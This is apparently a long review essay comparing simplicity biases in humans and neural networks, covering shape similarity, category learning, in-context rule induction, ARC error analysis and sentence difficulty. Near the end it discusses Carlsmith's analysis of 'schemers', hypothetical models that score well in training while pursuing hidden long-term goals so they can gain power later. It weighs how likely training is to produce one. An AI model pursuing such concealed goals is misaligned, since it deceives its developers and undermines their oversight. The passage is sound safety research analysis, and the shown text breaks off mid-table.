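Their last test used 24 familiar things, such as a giraffe, a key and a runner. Each appeared as a photograph, a line drawing and a composition of at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. For each photograph, the researchers ranked the 24 compositions by their distance from it in the network's representation. A perfect network would always rank the right one first, and guessing would give an average rank of 12.5. The best network averaged 2.2. Pajot and colleagues gave people a score of 1 without running the ranking test on them, on the grounds that everyone recognises the drawings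 immediately. (In a separate check, ten adults had named the selected pictures with more than 90% accuracy.)

### Agreeing on similarity without agreeing on simplicity

A correlation of 0.9 means that people and the best networks largely agree about which quadrilaterals resemble one another, though they may still disagree about which are simple. Both place the square near the rectangle and far from the irregular shapes, but a learner that found squares the most complicated shape could produce exactly the same distances as one that found them the simplest.

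The 2021 test comes closer to measuring simplicity, because it gives an error rate for each shape and so ranks the shapes by difficulty. The experiment with 68 shapes does this too, but the networks' scores there measure how easily someone could confuse the right answer with the wrong ones, whereas the length of a drawing program depends only on the right answer. Pajot and colleagues take the improvement from 0.54 to 0.71 as a sign that the networks lack some of people's explicit grasp of geometric rules. Another possible explanation is that a complicated shape is harder to remember for two seconds even if none of the wrong answers resembles it, which a score built from distances between shapes doesn't measure.

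How long people chose to study each shape would be a better guide to how simple they found it. Pajot and colleagues had these times but decided not to model them, because each time depends on a single shape rather than on the differences between several. So there is good evidence that some networks represent quadrilaterals much as people do, but much less evidence about whether the order from simplest to most complex is the same for both.

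As in Feldman's experiment on categories, nobody here had to choose between two hypotheses that fitted what they had seen.

### Design and experience

Pajot and colleagues also asked what made some networks more human-like than others. They predicted each network's match with people from its design, number of parameters, training method and training set size. Then they scrambled one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. For the quadrilaterals, the share of variation explained fell by 0.84 when they scrambled training set size, by 0.23 when they scrambled design, and by 0.05 or less for each of the other two factors.

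All the networks trained on the largest dataset (2 billion images) did better than the checklist of properties, and all those trained on the smallest (1.2 million images) did worse. Transformers seemed to have a small advantage over convolutional networks, but it disappeared when the researchers left out the older convolutional designs.

This can be reconciled with the experiments of Teney and colleagues, in which a different activation function changed the rule that a network learned from the same images. Pajot and colleagues compared only established designs, which engineers had already found to work well on photographs, while the training sets differed in size by a factor of more than 1,600. In a comparison like that, experience is likely to matter more than design. We can't tell from it what an unusual design would do with 2 billion images.

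The effect of training set size may also come from what larger sets contain. They are usually more varied and more likely to include diagrams, logos and geometry exercises, perhaps with shapes very like the ones in the tests. Pajot and colleagues say that nobody can check 2 billion images for this by hand. On the abstract drawings, the training method mattered more than the amount of data. DINO did better than CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and both did better than networks trained to classify images. However, the methods were used with training sets of different sizes, so it is hard to separate the effects of method and size.

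The results also don't show that people acquire their sense of regularity the way the networks did. The networks were trained on far more images than anyone sees while growing up, and preschoolers already find squares easier. Pajot and colleagues suggest that training a network may correspond better to evolution than to childhood. They also point out that most of the right angles and parallel lines in photographs come from things people built. People were drawing geometric patterns at least 73,000 years ago, presumably without having seen millions of examples. To explain where the preference originally came from, researchers would have to train a network on images without any such shapes.

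The contrast between people and other animals may also be less sharp than the baboon results suggested. A 2025 study reported that crows can recognise geometric regularity, though critics replied that it used very few shapes, and that these differed enough to tell apart without any geometry. According to Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, monkeys can generalise many ways of sorting pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on categories that human culture defines, which makes them more like networks trained on images alone than like people. DINOv3 also learns from images alone, yet it resembles people on quadrilaterals, so whether a network is more like monkeys or people can evidently depend on the task.

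### Outlines and textures

A quadrilateral on a plain background has no texture, so a network has to rely almost entirely on its shape. Most photographs contain both shape and texture. A cat has a cat-shaped outline and fur, for example, and a learner could use either to label ordinary pictures of cats correctly. As with the oatmeal rules, we can find out which one it uses only by testing cases where the two would lead to different answers.

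*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, September 2026) describes a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared how well people and more than 200 networks identified the objects. Some images were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

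Researchers disagree about whether more data would fix this. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don’t See Shape* that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks that pass information in only one direction, and that they need new architectures rather than more images. Modern convolutional networks did well on the quadrilaterals, which shows that such a network can represent a shape when shape is the only cue. This is compatible with his claim, which is about what the network relies on when texture is also available.

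### Dots from a flower bed

Eugenio Piasini and colleagues gave people and networks a task in which two explanations compete and one is simpler. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each trial showed two black shapes, one above the other, and ten red dots. The dots were scattered at random around a hidden point on one of the shapes, and the participant had to say which shape it was on. The instructions compared the shapes to flower beds and the dots to seeds from a single flower.

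Suppose one shape is a single point and the other is a line. The line is the more flexible explanation, because the hidden point could be anywhere along it. To judge the line fairly, we have to average over all those positions:

P(dots | line) = the average of P(dots | position) over every position on the line.

Most positions on a long line are far from the dots and make them very improbable, which lowers the average. Suppose the dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction, and their centre falls exactly halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The best position on the line then fits as well as the point does. But if the line is one unit long, its average is 70% of its best value, so the odds are 1.4 to 1 in favour of the point. If the line is four units long, the odds are 5 to 1. Both shapes were equally probable before the dots appeared, so the preference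 for the simpler shape comes entirely from the averaging.

When there is enough data, the result of this averaging is close to the fit of the best position minus four penalties. Each corresponds to a geometric property of the shape:

- **Dimensionality.** A line has one adjustable number and a point has none.
- **Boundary.** If the dots lie beyond the end of a line, the best position is the endpoint, and there are nearby positions on only one side of it.
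- **Volume.** A longer line includes more positions that could have produced quite different dots.
- **Robustness.** If a curve bends away from the dots, fewer of its positions are close to them than if it bends around them.

Only the first is a parameter count. None of them changes if we relabel the positions along the curve, so they avoid the trouble that a change of variables causes for some other measures of simplicity. (The experimenters still chose which two shapes to compare.)

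The researchers divided 202 people into four groups, each of which did a version of the task designed to test one penalty. Participants got feedback only after every 100 trials. Someone who applied the penalties perfectly would get only about five more answers right in total than someone who always chose the nearest shape, so participants had little chance to learn the penalties during the experiment.

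A second group of 201 people saw the same kinds of display but were asked to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that task, so taking it into account can only cause mistakes. The table shows how strongly people applied each penalty relative to the weight they gave to distance. A value of 0 means they ignored the penalty, and 1 is the ideal value for the original task.

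| Penalty | Asked which shape the dots came from | Asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

People kept their preference for simpler shapes when it no longer helped. The new instructions may have roughly halved the weight people gave to dimensionality, though both estimates are uncertain, and hardly changed the other weights. Imprecise perception can't easily explain the preference, because in simulations an observer with a blurred view of the dots leaned towards the more flexible shape. Piasini and colleagues think people were unsure which part of each shape was closest and so averaged over the possibilities without being asked to.

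People's weights were also far from ideal, too high for dimensionality and curvature and too low for length. Piasini and colleagues suggest that this reflects how easy each property is to work out. People can tell a point from a line at a glance, but to judge volume they have to consider the whole shape. If that is right, people's simplicity ordering depends partly on what is easy to compute.

The researchers then trained 50 networks of the same design on each task, varying only the random starting weights and the training examples. Each network received pictures of the two shapes and the coordinates of the dots. Networks trained to identify where the dots came from were more accurate than people and applied the penalties at nearly the ideal strength. Networks trained to choose the closer shape gave all four penalties almost no weight.

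Piasini and colleagues conclude that people have a general preference for simplicity and that the networks have one only when they are trained to. The first claim is well supported, at least for dots and lines. The second needs more care because the networks and the people learned their tasks so differently. The networks were trained on examples with the right answers, and in the second task this training directly penalised any preference for the less flexible shape. People had little more than an instruction and the habits of a lifetime.

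The penalties apply to the flexibility of the shapes, while the simplicity bias that Mingard and Teney measured applies to the function that the network computes. "Choose the closest shape" is a fairly simple function, so a network with a strong bias towards simple functions might well learn it, and would then show no preference for simple shapes.

The experiment therefore shows how these networks choose when their training teaches them whether to pick the closest shape or the more probable source of the dots, but not which they would pick if training left this open. Someone could test this by training them only on trials where the closest shape is also the more probable source, then testing them on trials where the two differ.

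## People and artificial learners compared on categories and rules

Categories allow a closer comparison than pictures, because researchers can write out the rule behind each category and measure how quickly people and networks learn it. Many of these experiments use Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six types of category. The most informative pair is type II ("hot or bright, but not both") and type IV ("at least two of the three features"). Adults usually learn type II faster, at least when the instructions encourage them to look for a rule, whereas a learner that favours insensitive functions should learn type IV faster.

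### The six types again

Some algebra shows why a network might learn type IV first. Let h, b and r be 1 if a bowl is hot, bright or reeking, and −1 if it isn't. Let the answer be 1 for a tasty bowl and −1 for any other. Every rule is then a weighted sum of the features and their products. For type IV, the sum is

answer = ½h + ½b + ½r − ½hbr.

The squared weights add up to 1, and each is the share of the variation in the answers that its term explains. Under type IV, the single features explain three quarters of the variation. Under type II, the answer is −hb, so the single features explain none of it.

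| Share of the variation explained by | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Pairs of features | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| All three together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

A learner that picks up the effects of single features before those of pairs should therefore follow the alternative order that Pape and colleagues describe: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. They regard the usual human order as specific to the standard experiment.

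Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2021), in *Modeling artificial category learning from pixels*, tested which order networks follow when they learn from pictures. They showed pictures of the eight objects to three networks already trained to classify photographs, then passed the networks' internal features to ALCOVE, a 1992 model of human category learning. ALCOVE stores examples, compares new objects with them, and learns how much attention to give each feature. Learning to ignore smell helps it with type II, because the eight bowls then form four pairs of identical ones, leaving half as much to learn. It can't do the same for type IV, where every feature matters.

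When ALCOVE received the three features directly, as on-or-off numbers, it produced the human order in 57% of runs. With pictures, it did so in only 19 of 486 runs, and those 19 all used the same network and the same set of pictures. Another quarter of the picture runs were nearly right, and almost all of these went wrong by placing type II after one of types III, IV and V. A small ordinary network used in place of ALCOVE never produced the human order with either kind of input.

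ALCOVE probably had trouble with pictures because the photograph networks describe each picture with 512 to 4,096 numbers. No single number has to represent size or colour, so ALCOVE had no single feature to ignore. These results average over the different ways of assigning visible properties to the three features. When Tartaglini and colleagues scored each assignment separately, even the ordinary network got the order right in 9.3% of runs. Most of these successes came when the type II rule depended on a particular pair of properties, such as colour and shape. The network's ordering therefore depends on how it represents the objects, much as description length depends on the choice of primitives.

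It also depends on what the network has learned before. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with the same design on different collections of tasks. They trained one on realistic tasks, using thousands of categories generated by the language model Claude 2, such as healthy and unhealthy foods described by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained another on artificial tasks in which a weighted sum of the features always separated the categories. They then froze the weights, so each transformer could learn a new category only from the examples in its input.

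The transformer trained on artificial tasks found type II as hard as type VI, and type IV easier than type III, as expected from the table for a learner that relies on single features. The transformer trained on realistic tasks was much closer to people, with types II to V clustered between types I and VI in difficulty. Its mean squared difference from the human learning curves was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the one trained on artificial tasks. But it learned much faster than people and stopped improving after four blocks of 16 trials.

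*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network trained on categories generated by a rule-based prior. Like Goodman and colleagues' Rational Rules model, the network usually learned type II more easily than type III. The order reversed when the researchers allowed for noisier examples, which makes sense because a learner that tolerates mistakes can do fairly well on type III with a single feature. Suitable training can therefore give a network something like the human order, but an ordinary network that starts from scratch on the eight objects shows little sign of it.

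### One feature or several

*Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (Hanson, Caglar and Hanson, 2018) tested whether networks, like people, learn categories more easily when they depend on a single feature. The simpler objects were eight rectangles of different heights, each with a line inside. One category depended on only the rectangle's height or only the line's position, and the other depended on both.

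The 20 people whose results the researchers kept learned the one-feature category faster than the other. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) learned both equally fast, as an earlier study had found. A network with two hidden layers learned the one-feature category faster, as people did. When the researchers used computer-generated faces instead of rectangles, people and both networks learned the supposedly simpler category faster.

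The rectangle results suggest that depth can make a network behave more like people. The face results are harder to interpret. Hanson and colleagues made the faces by varying two originals. In the easier task, each category contained the variations on one original; in the harder task, each category mixed variations on both. A learner that compared whole faces, without attending to any particular feature, would also find the first task easier.

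### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. They matched people and networks more closely by training one network for each person on that person's exact sequence of 240 examples. The categories were of type V, meaning that one feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

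Participants saw the two exceptions equally often overall, but on different schedules. The table shows the share of people and networks that followed each rule in a final test without feedback. (The rest followed some other rule or answered at random.)

| Share of exceptions during training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
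| Rising from 0% to 50% | 65% | 22% | 51% | 19% |
| 25% throughout | 44% | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| Falling from 50% to 0% | 19% | 57% | 29% | 58% |

People and networks both tended to find the one-feature rule first. When the share of exceptions stayed at 25%, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first block. That is worse than guessing, as we would expect if many of them were applying the rule to every bug. The networks also fell below chance on the exceptions before they recovered.

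The networks resemble people partly because the researchers adjusted the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match human accuracy. But a single setting had to fit all three schedules, and the rising schedule helped networks learn the exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings tried. People also did better on the ordinary bugs after the rising schedule, while the networks did slightly worse. This drop disappeared when all the networks finished with the same mixture of bugs, so it came from having just seen so many exceptions.

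Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit of starting with the rule to what happens inside the networks. Early in training, a network represents the bugs almost entirely along one dimension, the one the rule uses. The other features then have little effect on the output, so gradient descent hardly adjusts the weights that process them. Gradually adding exceptions helps the network recover those features. If this is right, gradual teaching should help most when a learner has recently got used to ignoring features.

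They tested this on 1,027 more people, who first learned to sort a different set of bugs. Some learned a one-feature rule and others learned an exclusive-or of two features. In the main task, gradual teaching raised the share who found the full rule from 42% to 79% among people who had first learned the one-feature rule, but only from 51% to 73% among those who had first learned exclusive-or. In networks, gradual teaching raised accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature rule and 1.8 after exclusive-or. When the researchers froze the hidden layer so that the earlier task couldn't change how the networks represented bugs, both groups of networks benefited equally.

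People and networks both carry a preference from one task into the next. Even for a single learner, a measured ranking of rules by simplicity may not last, because a few minutes of practice on another rule can change which rule that learner finds.

### A conjecture about all general learners

In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) propose that all sufficiently general learners share one order of difficulty for natural meanings, despite such differences. They think each description language only approximates this order.

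Their main evidence comes from quantifiers, which are words like "some" and "most". If most people in Seattle like hiking, then most people in Seattle like going outdoors, because "most" still applies when we replace hiking with something more general. Linguists call quantifiers monotone if they consistently allow this kind of replacement, or the reverse one, from general to specific. Networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which isn't monotone. The order of difficulty across many quantifiers was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which adults who learned an invented quantifier showed the same preference for monotone ones.

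The length of a category's description can vary greatly with the choice of language. Four on-or-off features define 65,536 categories. A language with nine logical operators can express each of these categories in at most eight symbols. Some take 16 symbols if "not both" is the only operator, and some take 35 if the operators are "or" and "not". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that neural networks generally need more training to learn logically complex categories, but the strength of this relationship depends on which operators the language allows.

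They accept that their conjecture is false if it covers all possible meanings, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. The conjecture therefore depends on which meanings count as natural and which learners count as general. The two transformers in Jagadish and colleagues' experiment had the same design but ordered the six types differently. A defender could reply that a transformer trained only on weighted sums isn't a general learner, but without an independent test of generality, any disagreement could be dismissed in this way.

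### Rules that language models infer from examples

A language model can learn a new concept from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested this with an invented word, "bnik". In a typical example, they told the model that there were 15 apples, that Alice had 10 of them, and whether she had "bnik" of the apples. After 20 examples, the model had to judge a new case.

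The researchers measured complexity by the number of operators in the shortest formula. "Fewer than 5" needs one, while "between 5 and 10" needs three, because it joins two comparisons with "and". As complexity rose from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2-9B. Across the four models tested, correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96.

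These correlations look stronger than they are, because each uses only five averages, and accuracy on individual concepts varied more. The measure also treats every number as equally simple, so "more than 50" and "more than 57" have the same complexity. Wang and colleagues compared their results with the general finding that people have more trouble with longer formulas, but did not test people on the same concepts.

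*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) did use a task with human data. The study converted Piantadosi and colleagues' "wudsy" experiment into text, describing each object with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle". Language models matched people's answers at least as well as the rule-based learners that had previously matched them best. But the two kinds of model made different predictions about the rules that people infer, so similar accuracy in predicting answers doesn't show that the two rank rules the same way.

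Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested this more directly by using examples that fitted two rules. They gave GPT-4 rows of zeros and ones, each with a label. One rule was to copy the first digit, and the other was to take the majority of three other digits. When both rules fitted every example, GPT-4 mostly labelled a new row by copying the first digit. When only the majority rule fitted, its answers agreed more with that rule. This looks like a preference for the simpler rule, but that rule always used the first digit, so GPT-4 may just have given special weight to the start of the row.

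Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers on two kinds of random sequences. In one kind, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol, and in the other they depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can fit either kind, because it can ignore the two earlier symbols. After training on both, the transformers used only the previous symbol when that was enough.

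The same kind of averaging that favoured a point over a line in the flower-bed experiment explains this result. With three possible symbols, the simpler family has six adjustable numbers and the larger one has 54. For a long sequence of T symbols, each adjustable number lowers the natural logarithm of a family's probability by about ½ ln T. If T is 300, the larger family's 48 extra numbers lower its log probability by about 137, so it is preferred only if it fits the sequence far better.

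However, when the researchers trained a transformer only on the more complex sequences, it kept using all three previous symbols even when one was enough. The preference for simplicity therefore came from training on a mixture of simple and complex tasks, not from the transformer design alone.

Despite their broad training, language models don't always produce good hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models problems with many valid explanations and checked whether they found the simplest. The models handled simple situations but struggled with complex ones, even with worked examples or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

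### Mistakes rewritten as programs

Correct answers reveal little about which rules a learner finds simpler, because two learners can reach the same answer by different rules. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

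In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. A frequent mistake is to colour the rightmost shape red instead. This fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers had answers from more than 1,700 people to 800 puzzles. They also collected ten answers per puzzle, on 400 of the puzzles, from the language model Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. They then searched for a program behind each mistake:

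1. They started from a program for the correct rule, written in a language with 160 basic functions for handling grids.
2. They gave another language model this program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer.
3. They ran the edited program, kept it only if it reproduced the mistake (allowing up to two wrong cells in larger grids), and deleted any lines that no longer affected the result.

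After excluding slips such as a single wrong cell, the researchers used this method to produce programs for 49% of the human mistakes and between 51% and 63% of the mistakes in each model configuration. These programs tended to be shorter than the correct ones, but the method cannot lengthen a program, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers as a control. On the 400 puzzles that the models also attempted, the programs for human mistakes were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5.2% for the control programs, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. On the other puzzles, the difference was 21.5 points.

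The models' mistakes showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in the less accurate configurations:

| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzles answered correctly | Shortening beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 29.3% |

(People answered about 60% correctly on a single attempt. The shortening figures for models come from 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration made mistakes.)

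Some of this shortening may come from errors rather than a preference for simple rules, because a program for a wrong answer can leave out steps that a correct one needs. The differences within GPT-OSS-120B are more informative because only the amount of reasoning changed. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough when a better one would take too much effort to find.

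The programs support this explanation. Only 1.7% of the human mistakes that the method could reproduce came from a rule that fitted every example and failed on the new grid. Another 20.9% came from rules that fitted some of the examples, and the rest came from rules that fitted none. For the models, the share from rules that fitted every example was also small, ranging from 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. So very few of these mistakes were choices between rules that fitted equally well, as in the taster's problem, and they are better evidence of where a learner stops searching than of how it makes such choices.

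Of the human rules that fitted only some of the examples in the same 400 puzzles, 41% fitted only the first one or more examples and 17% fitted only the last one or more. People may check the examples in order and stop early, although puzzle designers may also tend to put simpler examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar pattern.

### Different puzzles, the same tendency

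People and models both made mistakes with shorter programs, but they tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model configuration was 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort, which probably explains some of their agreement, but the fourth, a different model, also correlated more strongly with those three than with people.

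Two learners can both favour short rules and still find different puzzles easy. Suppose each tries rules in order of length in its own language and gives up after five symbols:

| Correct rule | Length for learner A | Length for learner B | Length in the researchers' language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect the pattern | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Repeat the pattern once for each colour in it | 8 | 3 | 10 |

Learners A and B each solve one of the two puzzles. A fails the second, perhaps by repeating the pattern twice whatever its colours, and B fails the first, perhaps by copying the pattern unchanged. Researchers can translate each mistake into their own language using fewer than ten symbols. They can correctly conclude that both learners oversimplify, even though the learners rank the two correct rules in opposite orders.

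Differences in language are one possible cause, but two learners with the same primitives could also search in a different order or perceive the grids differently. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepts only text, so it can't see a grid as a picture. People and models also made somewhat different mistakes. Programs for the models' mistakes added arithmetic in 10 to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people, while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. A classifier using counts of such changes could distinguish people from the two less accurate configurations, but not reliably from the two more accurate ones.

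The programming language also limits what the results can show. Its designer built it to solve ARC puzzles, and some of its functions, such as those that convert one type of data into another, have no obvious counterpart in human thought. There are many ways to write each correct rule, but the researchers measured shortening against only one. Because the method can't lengthen a program, it probably misses mistakes that make a rule too complicated.

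### Difficult sentences

People and language models agree more about which sentences are hard to understand. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four were kinds of garden-path sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. The others included sentences with several clauses nested inside one another.

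In most model families, the larger models ranked the seven kinds more like people did. The highest rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. With only seven items, a model would get that score if it swapped two pairs of neighbours in the human ranking. That score is also the best of 31 results, so it probably overstates how well a typical model agrees with people.

The main difference between people and the models was that the models did much worse on garden-path sentences than on the other kinds. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort answered 94% of questions about the other sentences correctly, but only 47% of those about garden-path sentences. People scored 32% and 26%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other sentences mostly strain working memory, where models have an advantage, while a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.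 The experiment may have increased that advantage, because people saw each word for less than half a second and couldn't go back, while the models could use the whole sentence when they answered.

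## Predicting what an artificial learner will infer

Suppose a developer trains a network on examples that fit several rules and wants to predict which one it will apply to new cases. The quickest guess is the rule that seems simplest to her. This guess fails if the network ranks the rules differently. For example, parity takes only a few words to state, but an ordinary network can fit examples of parity, or of its close relatives, with some other rule. The guess also fails if the network learns a rule she never thought of.

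Researchers have argued about this kind of guess most in connection with the goals that training might produce.

### Simplicity arguments about goals

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a training process scores the action with a number called the reward, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Different goals can lead to the same high-scoring actions, so the reward doesn't determine the goal, just as six tasted bowls don't determine the taster's rule. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares four kinds of model that would all score well in training:

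- a model whose goal is the one the developers specified, such as collecting gold coins during the task;
- a model with a different goal that happens to coincide with the specified one during training, such as collecting anything gold;
- a model whose goal is the reward itself;
- a model with some long-term goal, which scores well because doing so will help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls this a schemer.

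The first three need fairly specific goals, while a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate a schemer. If training favours simple goals, the simplest schemer goal is likely to be simpler than the simplest goal for any of the other three, because there are far more schemer goals to choose from. In the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's version of the argument, all the models have the same knowledge of the world and plan in the same way, so they differ in complexity only because their goals do.

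Carlsmith separates the simplicity argument for expecting schemers from a counting argument, according to which training will probably produce a schemer because more of the high-scoring models are schemers than not. The counting argument could hold even if no schemer had a simpler algorithm than the other models. He also warns against calling a result "simple" just because it is probable, since any bias would then count as a simplicity bias.

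### Program length and parameter count

Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by how long its algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a language like Python. Carlsmith points out that this length depends on the language, and he isn't convinced that the constant for translating between languages is small enough to ignore here. He prefers to count the parameters that the network uses for the algorithm, because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He leaves open exactly how to count them.

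A function with a short program can need many parameters in a neural network. A Python program for the parity of 40 inputs takes one line, because a loop can repeat the same step. The ReLU network described earlier needs 40 units, each with 40 weights and a constant, or about 1,700 parameters including the output weights. A single sine unit computes the same function with 41. The program is the same in both cases, so we can't use its length to predict how many parameters a network will need.

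Conversely, a goal that is complex to write in code can be simple for a language model. A Python program for "be honest" would be enormous because it would have to define honesty. A language model that already represents honesty might need only a few more parameters to make it a goal.

Neither measure is enough to predict what training will find, since gradient descent can fail to find a small network for parity even though one exists. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a random search for weights is more likely to find solutions that amount to narrow networks, which have few units per layer. Small networks can encode small logic circuits, so narrow networks are closely related to short programs, but they aren't the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it isn't yet known whether this bias toward narrow networks extends to all short programs. Belrose, a critic of arguments that use simplicity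 to predict scheming, has said that she doesn't mean Solomonoff's prior when she calls a network's function simple, and that she was still researching the right sense.

### How much simpler could a schemer's goal be?

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a separately published section of his report, Carlsmith estimates how much of a model's capacity a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

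Even this is too generous, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, reward and whatever else its training rewards. The relevant quantity is the extra information needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. In a toy picture, the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, and its goal is a pointer to one of them. If "pleasure" is number 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi is number 125,355, the pointers take 4 and 17 bits. But nothing guarantees that simpler concepts come earlier in the list. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

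Whether 50 parameters matter depends on how simplicity affects training, and Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters that can be used to increase reward elsewhere, 50 of them are negligible. But training might also have an inductive bias towards simplicity, and then the share of capacity is the wrong measure. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks, each extra bit of estimated complexity roughly halved a function's probability. If goals in large models worked the same way, a 50-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of about a million billion. Nobody has shown that they do, but Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule it out.

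Training could also overcome a large initial advantage. Carlsmith supposes that each step of gradient descent at least halves the range of possible goals. Fifty steps would then cancel a 50-bit advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. But this works only if the candidate goals earn different rewards, which they won't if they lead to the same actions throughout training. Carlsmith expects some difference in reward, because a schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its goal. This extra reasoning could take time and might need parameters of its own, in which case the models would differ in the complexity of their reasoning as well as their goals.

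Carlsmith also tests the argument by its predictions. If training selected strongly for the simplest possible goal, regardless of the path it took, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, then a model trained to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. Someone could reply that the concepts used most in training become the simplest for the model to pursue, but that would also make the specified goal and the reward simpler. He suggests that "threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more to our ancestors. A developer's sense of which goals are simple reflects that history, which a network doesn't share.

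A simplicity bias could also help developers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that human feedback, though flawed, is close enough to what people want that the intended behaviour is the simplest way to fit it. A model would then have to learn something more complicated to reproduce its errors. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The strong model recovered more of the right answers if it had first trained on related material without labels. One explanation is that the earlier training made the true pattern simpler for it than the weaker model's mistakes.

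Both the hopeful argument and the worrying one depend on a ranking of goals by how readily a network learns them, and nobody has measured one. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than the other models, but that the difference may be very small, and he gives the argument little weight on its own.

### Inferring what a person wants

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an artificial learner observes how a person acts and tries to infer her reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation. Most methods assume that she chooses well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the learner has to infer how she makes decisions as well as what she values. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that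 a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer both.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a planner is a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. A person's planner contains all her rationality and biases. A planner p and a reward function R fit her policy π if p(R) = π.

If the taster eats oatmeal when the cake is in the cupboard but eats the cake when it is on the table, a friend would probably say that she prefers oatmeal and gives in to temptation. This explanation and four others, listed in the table, fit her behaviour exactly. The first number in each pair is the value of oatmeal, and the second is the value of cake.

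| Explanation | Values when the cake is hidden | Values when it is on the table | How she chooses | What an assistant should serve |
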